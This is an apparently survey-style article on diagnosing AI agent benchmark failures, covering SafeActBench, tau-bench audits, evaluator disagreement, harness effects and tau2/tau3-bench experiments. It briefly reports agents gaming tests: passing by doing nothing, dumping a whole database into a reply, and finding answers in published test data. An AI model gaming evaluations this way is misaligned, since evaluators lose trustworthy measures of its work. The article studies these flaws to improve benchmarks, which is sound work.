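
In ZCode, GLM acts in almost every run, usually too early. In Inspect, it acts too early less than half as often but takes no action in 37 runs. A developer would want the first agent to act later and the second to finish the task.

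These figures also show how unreliable the product can be as a forecast. If GLM in ZCode always waited for the evidence and its success rate after waiting stayed the same, it would succeed in about 97 of 100 runs. But moving it to Inspect cut premature actions from 66 to 29 without raising success.

Similar success rates can hide many differences on individual cases. Across the interactive protocols, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 62.1% of runs in Qwen Code and 59.3% in Inspect. When Lin and colleagues took the majority result of the three runs, the two harnesses had different results on 134 of 570 cases. The model solved 75 of these only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect.

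The multi-action protocols add ways to fail. Success ranged from 12.1% to 65.2% in V2 and from 34.1% to 65.9% in V3. Agents sometimes reached an action with a requirement still open or completed only part of the workflow. GLM in ZCode left a requirement open in 80.3% of V2 runs. In one V2 run, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly passed on the identifier from its first action, but then entered a change number where the second action needed a service name.

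Three configurations were much better at judging actions than at doing the work. Given all the evidence, they judged 95% to 99% of proposed actions correctly on 100 V1 cases, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases themselves. In a further comparison, the agents received the proposed action in both conditions and only had to decide whether it should go ahead. Most gaps then shrank to between 5 and 13 points, and for GLM in Inspect the gap reversed. Much of the original gap may therefore come from having to construct the action, or from the stricter scoring of complete runs.

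Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from 43 V1 cases and tested three configurations. The agents acted less often, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that would normally return the missing record, so a check for the right lookup call would have missed nearly all of these failures. The agents acted even less often when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek acted in 6 of the 43 cases with that claim, compared with 23 without it.

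### Fixing the evidence stage

Lin and colleagues tried to fix how the agent goes from evidence to action. They added a layer that makes it list open questions, choose lookups to answer them, record the results in a ledger and cite its evidence before it submits anything. These are the success rates before and after the change.

| Model and harness | V1 | V3 | All interactive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
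| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 58.8% → 78.6% | 53.8% → 65.2% | 62.1% → 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.7% → 74.0% | 64.4% → 32.6% | 60.7% → 58.1% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 32.1% → 27.5% | 34.1% → 26.5% | 28.6% → 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 60.3% → 66.4% | 65.9% → 39.4% | 62.6% → 53.5% |

Three of the four models improved on single actions, where premature action had been the main problem, but only Qwen improved overall. This shows that a sensible fix for a correctly identified weakness can still lower the overall success rate. It isn't a clean test of whether later rates stay the same, because the layer organises the investigation without ensuring that the agent completes it, and about 11% of GPT's runs didn't finish.

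Another version of the layer collects much of the evidence automatically in V2 and V3. All ten configurations improved overall with this version, though seven gained a point or less. GLM in ZCode gained 16.2 points, almost entirely in the multi-action protocols. Its success rate rose from 12.1% to 58.0% in V2 but barely changed in V1.

### Failing before the tested skill comes into play

Conditional success rates can also change how good an agent looks at a particular skill. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied long computer-security exercises in which an agent must find a piece of information, complete several intermediate steps and then use the information again. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information in only 6 of 15 runs, and it succeeded in 5 of those 6. Its overall success rate, 5 of 15, makes it look poor at remembering and reusing information because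 that rate includes the 9 runs in which it never found the information.

Shao and colleagues tested this diagnosis with a short hint about how to search, which did not reveal the information or its location. Other runs received an equally long message with no useful content. The hint raised the share of runs that found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. With the uninformative message, 56 of the 57 runs that found the information succeeded. At that rate, the hint should have produced a success rate of about 94%, and the measured rate was 94.3%. Multiplying the success rates of the steps can therefore predict the effect of a fix well when the fix does not affect the later steps.

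The diagnosis didn't hold for a newer model. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the information in 98.9% of runs with the uninformative message but in only 79.1% with the hint. Across all conditions, it succeeded in 36.1% of the runs in which it found the information, compared with 97.6% for the older model. A developer relying on the earlier diagnosis would have tried to help the newer model find the information, when it usually failed after finding it.

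### The case for end-to-end scores

The strongest reason to score outcomes is that users need them. A customer who wants her parcel sent to a new address doesn't care how many lookups the agent made. A company choosing between two finished agents can't repair either one, so agent B's better tool choice doesn't help the company if both agents deliver 60 parcels out of 100. An end-to-end score also works for agents with completely different designs, whereas SeeAct's planning and grounding stages have no exact counterpart in an agent that writes code.

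Scoring the steps can also be unfair. Mind2Web accepts only the action that a person was recorded taking at each step. Röder and colleagues classified errors by Gemini 1.5 Pro by hand and found that about half were reasonable alternatives, such as opening the Nike page instead of the shoe category, or filtering by colour before size when the person had done the reverse. When they added some of these alternatives to the answer key, accuracy rose by up to 8.3%. Like Anthropic, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. A strict step-by-step score would also penalise an agent for mistakes that it later fixed.

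Only an end-to-end score can show whether a repair worked. The lettered list appeared to work when judged by SeeAct's grounding scores, and the evidence layer appeared to work for Claude when judged on single actions. For tests meant to catch new faults, Anthropic recommends tasks that the agent already passes nearly every time, so that any drop in the overall rate is a warning.

Most objections to scoring steps are objections to requiring a single fixed path. An evaluator can instead check only for what every valid path must include. SafeActBench's program accepted all 395 traces to which Lin and colleagues had added lookups, all 132 in which they had swapped independent actions, and all 89 in which a different tool supplied the same fact. It rejected all 50 traces in which the evidence was out of date or concerned the wrong person or object. Such checks also allow an agent to recover from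 failed attempts, because they test only whether it had the evidence by the time it acted.

Outcome checks compare the result with an answer fixed in advance, so they can reject a good solution that the designers didn't foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

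Users sometimes care about how an agent reaches a result as well as the result itself. An agent that refunds a charge without checking it may happen to be right, which satisfies the customer, but the company has reason to object because it has to pay if the next unchecked refund is wrong. SafeActBench counts an unchecked refund as a failure whether or not it was correct, while a check of the final database would catch only an incorrect one.

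Shao and colleagues regard end-to-end success and checkpoints as complementary, because the first measures overall reliability and the second show where runs fail. Checkpoints are hard to set in practice because they require knowing what every valid path must include. For a refund, most of these requirements come from the company's policy, but open-ended research has no such policy. Even in SafeActBench, where the requirements were already written down, pairs of human reviewers initially disagreed in about 13% of judgements on whether the evidence met a requirement.

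## When the test is wrong: audits of tasks and evaluators

Some runs scored as failures didn't really fail, so anyone looking for the cause has to check the test as well as the agent. The task may have been impossible, or the simulated customer may have given the wrong information. A tool may have malfunctioned, the harness may have misread a valid call, or the evaluator may have used a faulty answer key. A false failure is a run that the evaluator rejects even though the agent did what it should, and a false pass is one that it accepts even though the agent didn't.

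These errors can cancel out in a score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, but the evaluator rejects 10 of the successes and accepts 10 of the failures. The score is still 60%, which is correct. But 10 of the 40 recorded failures are actually successes, and a developer who reads only those 40 runs will miss 10 real failures.

### An agent that does nothing

An agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35.2%, in the original tests.

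The empty replies pass because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, and an agent that does nothing leaves it unchanged too.

Not every agent earns the 38%, because an agent that gives in and changes the ticket fails. These tasks therefore do test whether an active agent can hold back. But an agent that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal gets the same reward as one that never read the request. Requiring the relevant lookup, as *MANTRA* does, would distinguish these two agents.

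Zhu, Jin and colleagues also found tasks that an agent could pass by printing the entire database. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database, and the evaluator accepts it anywhere in the reply.

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" sets two requirements for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that the evaluator accepts a run if and only if the agent solved the task. A checklist based on these requirements was applied to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

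### The 24 faulty airline tasks

The Princeton researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) list known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* still reports results on all 50, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26. The faults include:

- answer keys with the wrong passenger details or the wrong type of value
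- answer keys that contradict the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the agent must not cancel
- ambiguous or incomplete task descriptions
- dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible

A wrong passenger detail makes correct runs fail. An answer key that contradicts the policy is worse, because it also rewards an agent for breaking the rules. If the task description is ambiguous, the result may depend on which reading the agent chooses.

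The highest score is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 left after removing the faulty ones. If both lists cover the same agents and runs, the agent that scored 83.1% passed at most about a third of the faulty tasks. It probably failed some of those tasks despite behaving correctly, and it may have passed others by making mistakes that matched the answer key.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four attempts to find faulty airline tasks. The paper's researchers and a team at Amazon each checked the tasks by hand, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each checked them automatically. The models received the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key. They first had to check whether the agent had clearly broken the written policy, giving it the benefit of the doubt where the policy was ambiguous. If it hadn't, they checked whether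 it had reasonably followed the customer's instructions.

Reviewers who start from the policy rather than the answer key are less likely to blame an agent for departing from a faulty key. Yao and colleagues may have made that mistake. Sierra has since repaired tasks in τ³-bench.

### Experts against evaluators

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared official verdicts with those of human experts on 496 runs from BFCL V4, τ²-bench, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas. The last two test agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. Three experts read each full trace and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They spent 89 hours on this, or just under 11 minutes per run.

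| Benchmark | Basis of the official verdict | Runs | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the answer against reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL V4 | Calls and the state of the simulator | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the run | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

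Vaghasiya and colleagues break the errors down by direction only for τ²-bench, where 8 of the 11 were false failures and 3 were false passes. The official score was therefore too low by 5 runs, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the other three benchmarks, the errors could have raised or lowered the score.

Each benchmark's figure also comes from a single agent, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three. A different agent would take different paths and run into different faults, so 18.5% isn't a general error rate for tool-use benchmarks.

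For BFCL, the researchers looked more closely at 50 conversations from the base version. The official evaluator passed 25 and failed 25. It attributed 20 of the failures to a mismatch in the simulator's state, so a developer would see the same error name for all 20, even though the causes differed. In some, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, or the evaluator stopped the run before the agent could correct itself.

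The experts' standard is also open to question, because they asked whether the user got what she wanted, and in τ²-bench the right response is sometimes to refuse. In one run that they classified as a false pass, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred her to a human without returning anything. The answer key specified an unchanged database, which suggests that the test's designers didn't expect a return. The agent may have handled the customer badly, but the experts and the designers may also have disagreed about what she was entitled to.

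### An answer of $708

In a much clearer false failure, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list the task under retail, but it presumably comes from the airline domain.) She had two others, 7WPL39 for $402 and 3EMQJ6 for $306, and the agent told her the total was $708.

The agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected final state. But the answer key required the string "1628" in the reply, a total that included the reservations the user was cancelling. The reply failed the answer check, so the whole run scored 0.

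An agent that misunderstood the question and included the cancelled flights would have passed. A developer who trusted the failing grade might conclude that the agent can't add or that it lost track of a reservation, and start fixing a step that worked.

### Twenty-three scores for one agent

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks). The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points, so two runs chosen at random would typically differ by about 6 points.

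To score a run, a language model first reads the task and lists the key points a good solution should cover, then judges the agent's run against that list. Since the model writes a new list each time, it can judge the same behaviour by different criteria on different runs. People had written out the steps of each task, but the scorer uses their notes only if the model fails to produce a list. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the model LiveMCPBench's developers recommended.

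The agent also behaved differently from run to run, so the judge doesn't account for all of the 18.9-point spread. Isolating the judge's effect would require scoring the same recorded runs repeatedly. Still, the variation is surprisingly large. If the 95 tasks were independent and each had a 69.4% chance of passing on every run, the standard deviation of the pass rate would be 4.7 points. It would be smaller if the chances differed between tasks but had the same average. Either the verdicts on most tasks varied almost at random from run to run, or something, such as a server outage, affected many tasks at once.

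### Three verdicts instead of one

As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues propose replacing the single verdict with three:

$$\mathbf{c} = (C_{\text{tool}}, C_{\text{task}}, C_{\text{outcome}})$$

Roughly, the three parts cover whether the agent made the right calls (tool invocation), whether it did what the user asked (task completion) and whether the evidence confirms the result (outcome verification). An agent that writes a correct call but never retries after the server fails would pass on tool invocation and fail on the other two. But a failure on tool invocation could still mean either the wrong function or a wrong argument, and no part covers how the agent interprets a result.

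They also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, code checks facts about the simulated environment, such as whether a file exists. A language model then judges qualities such as the clarity of the reply, but it can't overrule a failed check. If a call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to repair it, and the benchmark records repaired successes separately from first-time ones.

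On 70 tasks with six models, Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. All 19 disagreements were false failures. Vaghasiya and Bhat work at CoreThink AI and their two co-authors at Stanford. The team has its own benchmark to promote, so it has an interest in finding fault with others. They acknowledge that the tasks and models differ from those in the audit, so the 95.5% isn't directly comparable with the other benchmarks' figures.

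Even this level of agreement can distort a comparison between models. Tool-Veritas passed GLM-5 on 62 tasks and GPT-4o mini on 58, but the experts passed both on 64.

### Tools that don't match their descriptions

An audit that compares verdicts with traces usually assumes that the tools work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* They checked 34 functions that change records, from four benchmarks, against the functions' descriptions and confirmed seven defects.

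In τ²-bench's simulated phone company, the function `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the code that should enforce this is switched off, so an agent can add data to a suspended line and bill the customer for it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the evaluator would detect the fault by constructing 1,120 runs that suspend a line, add data and then reactivate the line. All of them received the full reward. When the researchers repaired the function and repeated the runs, all 1,120 failed. Because the researchers wrote the runs for this test, the result doesn't measure how often real agents do this. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the function on an inactive line, so replaying them wouldn't reveal the fault.

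A more serious problem with MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's records, is that its harness doesn't make the changes an agent requests. It still returns the message that the request "executed successfully". The developers describe this deliberate simplification in their paper, but the agent isn't told. The evaluator treats the success message as evidence that the agent made the change, so the reported success rate for these tasks measures whether the agent wrote the right request, much as call matching does.

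### The same model in another harness

A model can also fail because it works poorly with the harness. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks, including AgentBench, BFCL and τ-bench, into a single harness and kept each benchmark's success criteria. They tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. The table compares some of their results with the scores from the original harnesses.

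| Tasks | Model | Original | UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench database | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench database | Llama 2 70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 44.0% |
| τ-bench airline | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | 38.0% |
| τ²-bench retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
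| τ²-bench telecom | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain on the database tasks to the parser, based on the traces. UniACE uses structured tool calls instead of the text format that ended many of AgentBench's database runs, so fewer runs fail before anyone can see whether the SQL is right.

GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks when both ran in UniACE, a shared harness. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote short calls that UniACE could run directly, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its calls or broke the format. If so, the new harness has introduced a fault of its own, and it would be strange to conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo is the better customer-service agent. The researchers present a shared harness as a known condition under which to compare models, and don't claim that it removes such effects.

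GPT-3.5 Turbo's new airline score is 38.0%, the same as an agent gets for doing nothing. It took about eight steps per task, so it wasn't idle, but part of the gain could have come just from the harness leading it to change fewer records.

Parsing failures can also make an agent look safer than it is. When the researchers moved Agent-SafetyBench, a test of harmful behaviour, into UniACE, Llama 3.1 70B's share of safe interactions fell from 31.2% to 21.0%. They suggest this happened because more of the model's calls ran, including the unsafe ones.

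Tasks that use the live web add another source of failure. Pages disappear, websites block automated visitors, and search tools return ad-filled pages that use up the model's context window. Zhu, Li and colleagues ran BFCL's web search questions once on the live web and once on saved copies of the reference pages. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on the live web and 59.0% on the copies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.0% and 78.5%. They warn against attributing these gaps to web faults alone, because the saved collection also changes what the agent can find and how it searches.

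### Reading the logs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 tests of nine models on nine benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they used language models to search the recorded runs for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

Kapoor and colleagues found from the τ-bench logs that an agent supplied with the official code had instructions containing worked examples, some of which were actual tasks from the test. Success rates alone would not have revealed this leak. They discovered it only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the agent's results.

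Other false passes came from agents that found the test answers online. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research, agents found the correct answer in the published test data or a paper.

Some recorded failures were also false. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but the instructions in the agent's harness were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the evaluator graded the explanation as a wrong answer.

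On AssistantBench and two benchmarks of scientific work, agents met at least one obstacle outside their control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since an agent may get around a crashed browser and then fail because it misread a page.

### Automated audits

Reading every trace by hand is slow, and a human reviewer may overlook an assumption that seems obvious to an expert. Several groups have therefore used language models to inspect the benchmark itself. *AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called COBA, which treats a task as four connected parts: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. COBA uses fixed rules and a language model's review to look for mismatches between these parts.

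*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses a model to audit benchmark tasks. The model receives the instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment description. It works out what the instruction requires, then checks whether the reference solution does that, whether the script tests it, and whether the instruction leaves anything out. It also looks for missing software and wrong file paths. Finally, it merges findings that a single repair would fix, and rates the severity of each finding and its confidence in it.

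In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, the instruction is to list drugs as SMILES codes, which describe molecules in text, but the grading script checks for the name "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instruction fails, although the instruction and the script each look reasonable when read alone. The benchmark's creators confirmed this defect and 11 others, all of which expert reviewers had missed over several rounds of review.

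Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 problems. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 exactly, and five models together identified 20. The five-model audit cost less than $15. But the models produced 383 findings between them, counting duplicates, and a person still has to decide which are real. BenchGuard excludes open-ended conversations, so its results don't show how well such a tool would work on τ-bench.

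A much larger audit, by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor, an agent that reads the files behind each task, reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use. People have confirmed only a sample of these findings.

The same auditor can also read recorded runs. Wang and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for agents that work in a terminal. The maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 problems, and the auditor found 14 of them. Ten of its 24 findings didn't exactly match a listed problem, though some of those may be real faults that the maintainers missed.

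Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and repaired them. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. So a faulty benchmark may still identify the better agent, at least when its faults affect all agents alike. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know why an agent failed, because defective tasks cause some of the failures.

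### What an audit can locate

An audit can find faults in the task, tools, harness or evaluator, and remove false failures before anyone diagnoses the agent. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software. They first decided whether each failure was genuine, and only then looked for the agent's earliest decisive mistake.

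Dong and colleagues sampled 150 recorded failures and found that 122 were genuine. The evaluator had wrongly rejected 16 runs, the task was broken in 7, and the evidence was unclear in 5. Evaluator errors and broken tasks together accounted for 15.3% of the failures, ranging from none of the 24 on WorkArena to 5 of the 23 on WebArena. Because the sample included only failures, it couldn't be used to estimate how many recorded successes were false.

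False failures make up a larger share of the recorded failures as agents improve. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of successful runs and makes no other mistakes. If an agent truly succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, the evaluator records 73 failures, of which 3 are false. If a better agent succeeds in 90, the evaluator records 19 failures, of which 9 are false. A developer working on a strong agent therefore has more reason to check that a recorded failure is real before looking for its cause.

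An audit's method also limits what it can find. Reading one agent's traces reveals only the faults that agent runs into, and inspecting files can miss problems that appear only when the software runs. Neither method is likely to find the disabled check in `refuel_data` unless the agent uses the function on a suspended line or the inspector compares the code with its description.

An audit of the benchmark doesn't explain the failures that the evaluator scored correctly. The best agent on the 26 clean airline tasks still fails about 17% of its runs, and each of those runs gets the same reward of 0. Even a confirmed fault in the benchmark doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have succeeded, because the agent may also have made a mistake in the same run. To find out, someone has to fix the fault and rerun the task, preferably several times.

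## τ²-bench and τ³-bench: changing one condition to find the source of failure

Rerunning tasks with one condition changed can also help explain an agent's own failures. Yao and colleagues did this by removing the company policy from τ-bench, and its two successors rely on such comparisons much more. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. τ²-bench tests agents both guiding a customer and working alone. τ³-bench adds banking tasks, in which researchers can give the agent exactly the documents it needs, and a spoken version of the older tasks.

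### A customer with her own tools

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers also have to act, as people do when a support line asks them to restart their phone. The agent has 13 functions for reading and changing the company's records. The customer, still a language model, has 30 for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone. The agent can't use the customer's functions, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

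A program assembles the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions to cause it, to repair it and to check the result. For a phone stuck in airplane mode, these are `set_airplane_mode(True)`, `toggle_airplane_mode()` and `assert_service_status("connected")`. A task contains at most one fault from each of 15 groups, so that its faults don't conflict. The program confirms that the full set of repairs solves each task and that no smaller subset does. It can generate 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

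Suppose a customer's mobile data doesn't work because her phone is in airplane mode and the company has roaming switched off for her line. The agent asks her to look at the status bar. She calls the function that reads it and reports that airplane mode is on. The agent asks her to turn it off, and she does, but the data still doesn't work. The agent then looks up her line and calls `enable_roaming` itself.

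The evaluator checks only whether the service works at the end, so the agent can fix it in any way. It can't pass by doing nothing, as it can on some of τ-bench's airline tasks. But a failed run still doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may never have considered roaming, or it may have understood both faults but explained a step so badly that the customer changed the wrong setting.

### The agent on its own

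To separate these explanations, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three conditions:

- Default: the agent guides the customer.
- No-User: the agent receives a ticket with the problem and the criteria for success, and controls both sets of functions itself.
- Oracle Plan: the customer is back, but the agent receives the full list of calls that solve the task, including the ones she has to make.

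The agent still has to work out what is wrong when there is no customer, but when it is given the plan, it only has to get the repairs done. The table shows success rates for the first two conditions, with the No-User scores calculated from the reported drops.

| Model | No-User | Default | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | about 67% | 42% | 25 points |

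If the customer only adds ways to fail, these figures imply that out of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 would fail 48 on its own and another 18 because it has to work through a customer. For o4-mini, the numbers are 33 and 25. By this arithmetic, both models fail more runs because of reasoning than because of the customer, although Barres and colleagues stress communication and coordination as the critical bottleneck.

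It's also unclear whether o4-mini is worse with customers than GPT-4.1, although its score drops more. With a customer, o4-mini keeps 42 of its 67 successes (63%), and GPT-4.1 keeps 34 of 52 (65%). o4-mini may lose more points only because it scores higher without a customer.

Supplying the plan helped both models, but it helped o4-mini more. Barres and colleagues infer that o4-mini makes better use of a known solution. They also tried a more detailed policy that sets out the workflow for each kind of problem. This policy slightly improved results in the Default and No-User conditions but worsened them when the agent already had the plan, perhaps because two sets of instructions confused it.

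When they had to guide a customer, both models solved almost no tasks that needed more than seven actions. Working alone raised their scores by under 20 points on these long tasks, compared with 30 to 40 points on short ones, so the customer can't be the only obstacle in long tasks.

Removing the customer changes more than the need to communicate. The ticket tells the agent what counts as success, which it otherwise has to infer, and direct access to the phone spares it from relying on someone else's report. It also removes the simulated customer's own mistakes. Human reviewers found mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations, so these could account for up to about 6 of GPT-4.1's 18 points. (The rates were 12% in retail and 13% in the airline domain, where the customer has no phone to constrain what she says.)

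Agents also generally did better with a 41-year-old office administrator who uses her phone with ease than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. When the customer had no description, agents did about as well as they did with the librarian, or worse.

### Giving the agent the right documents

τ³-bench's bank makes a different ability testable. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, replaced the single policy with 698 documents about products, rules and internal procedures. An average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 functions. Another 51 exist, but it can use one only after finding its name in the documents.

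In one of the 97 tasks, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order matters. Many agents handle the requests in the order she makes them.

An agent can fail such a task because it never finds the rule or because it finds the rule and misapplies it. Shi and colleagues therefore compared agents that had to search for documents to agents that were given exactly the documents they needed. For the agents that had to search, the table shows results from the search method that worked best on average, in which the agent uses ordinary terminal commands to explore the documents as files.

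| Model | Terminal search | Documents supplied | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% | 4.1 |

Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench summarises this as a rise from about 25% to just 40%, but the 25% is GPT-5.2's score and the 40% is Claude Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2 gained only 7 points. The two models were almost tied when they had to search, but having the right documents helped Claude about twice as much, so a developer using Claude has more reason to improve the search than one using GPT-5.2. For both models, the larger problem comes after the search, since even Claude failed 60% of the tasks when it was given the right documents.

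The 15 points that Claude gained from the hand-picked documents can't all be attributed to better search. With that set, the agent also avoids some 680 irrelevant documents and can see which rules apply and which hidden functions it will need. When Shi and colleagues put the entire collection into the instructions of three models that could take in that much text, every necessary document was present. The best score was still only about 12%, well below what the same models achieved by searching.

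With no documents, the average score was about 2%. It wasn't zero because two of the 97 tasks test whether an agent makes things up when it lacks information.

The researchers also counted how many of the necessary documents ever appeared in the agent's input. With the same search engine, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of them and GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved 28%, so the difference must come from the queries the models wrote. But agents with terminal access scored higher without consistently retrieving more of the right documents, so the number retrieved doesn't explain their higher scores.

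Other developers can repeat this kind of experiment, because Inspect Evals' documentation describes a setting that changes how the agent reaches the documents.

### The same tasks by telephone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks in which the customer talks to the agent over a simulated phone line. It tests voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI that take in and produce speech directly. In the "clean" condition, callers have American accents and don't interrupt, and there is no background noise. In the "realistic" condition, callers have varied accents, phone from noisy places, interrupt, cough and murmur "mm-hmm". Each voice column gives the clean score and then the realistic one.

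| Domain | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 45% → 30% | 71% → 45% | 48% → 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28% → 30% | 48% → 40% | 46% → 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 20% → 18% | 28% → 21% | 58% → 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 31% → 26% | 49% → 35% | 51% → 38% |

The measured loss from switching from text to speech depends on which text model is used for comparison. The best voice model under clean conditions is 34 points behind GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, but only 3 points behind GPT-4.1, which doesn't. In telecom, xAI's voice model scores 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, but this doesn't show that speech makes repairs easier, because the models also differ.

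In *τ-voice*, a later post about the benchmark, Sierra argues that text and voice scores are directly comparable because the tasks, tools, policies and evaluator are identical. However, the text and voice agents use different models. In the original experiments, the voice agents also had extra instructions about asking callers to spell their names, and a language model checked what they told the caller instead of τ²-bench's exact text match. Sierra acknowledges that the cleanest test would put a speech recogniser and synthesiser around an ordinary text model, but it hadn't yet published that comparison.

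A later result suggests that much of the gap came from the models. In April 2026, a new xAI voice model that reasons explicitly scored 67%, up from 38% for its best predecessor about two months earlier. Both models used speech. The new model may differ in other ways too, but the lack of explicit reasoning probably explains a good part of the gap that had seemed to come from speech.

The comparison between clean and realistic calls is sounder because it measures each model against itself. Ray and colleagues extended this comparison by adding one difficulty at a time to the retail calls.

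| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents cost xAI's model 18 points and Google's only 1, so their developers would have different priorities. (The accents come from synthetic voices, which may not affect a model as real speakers would.)

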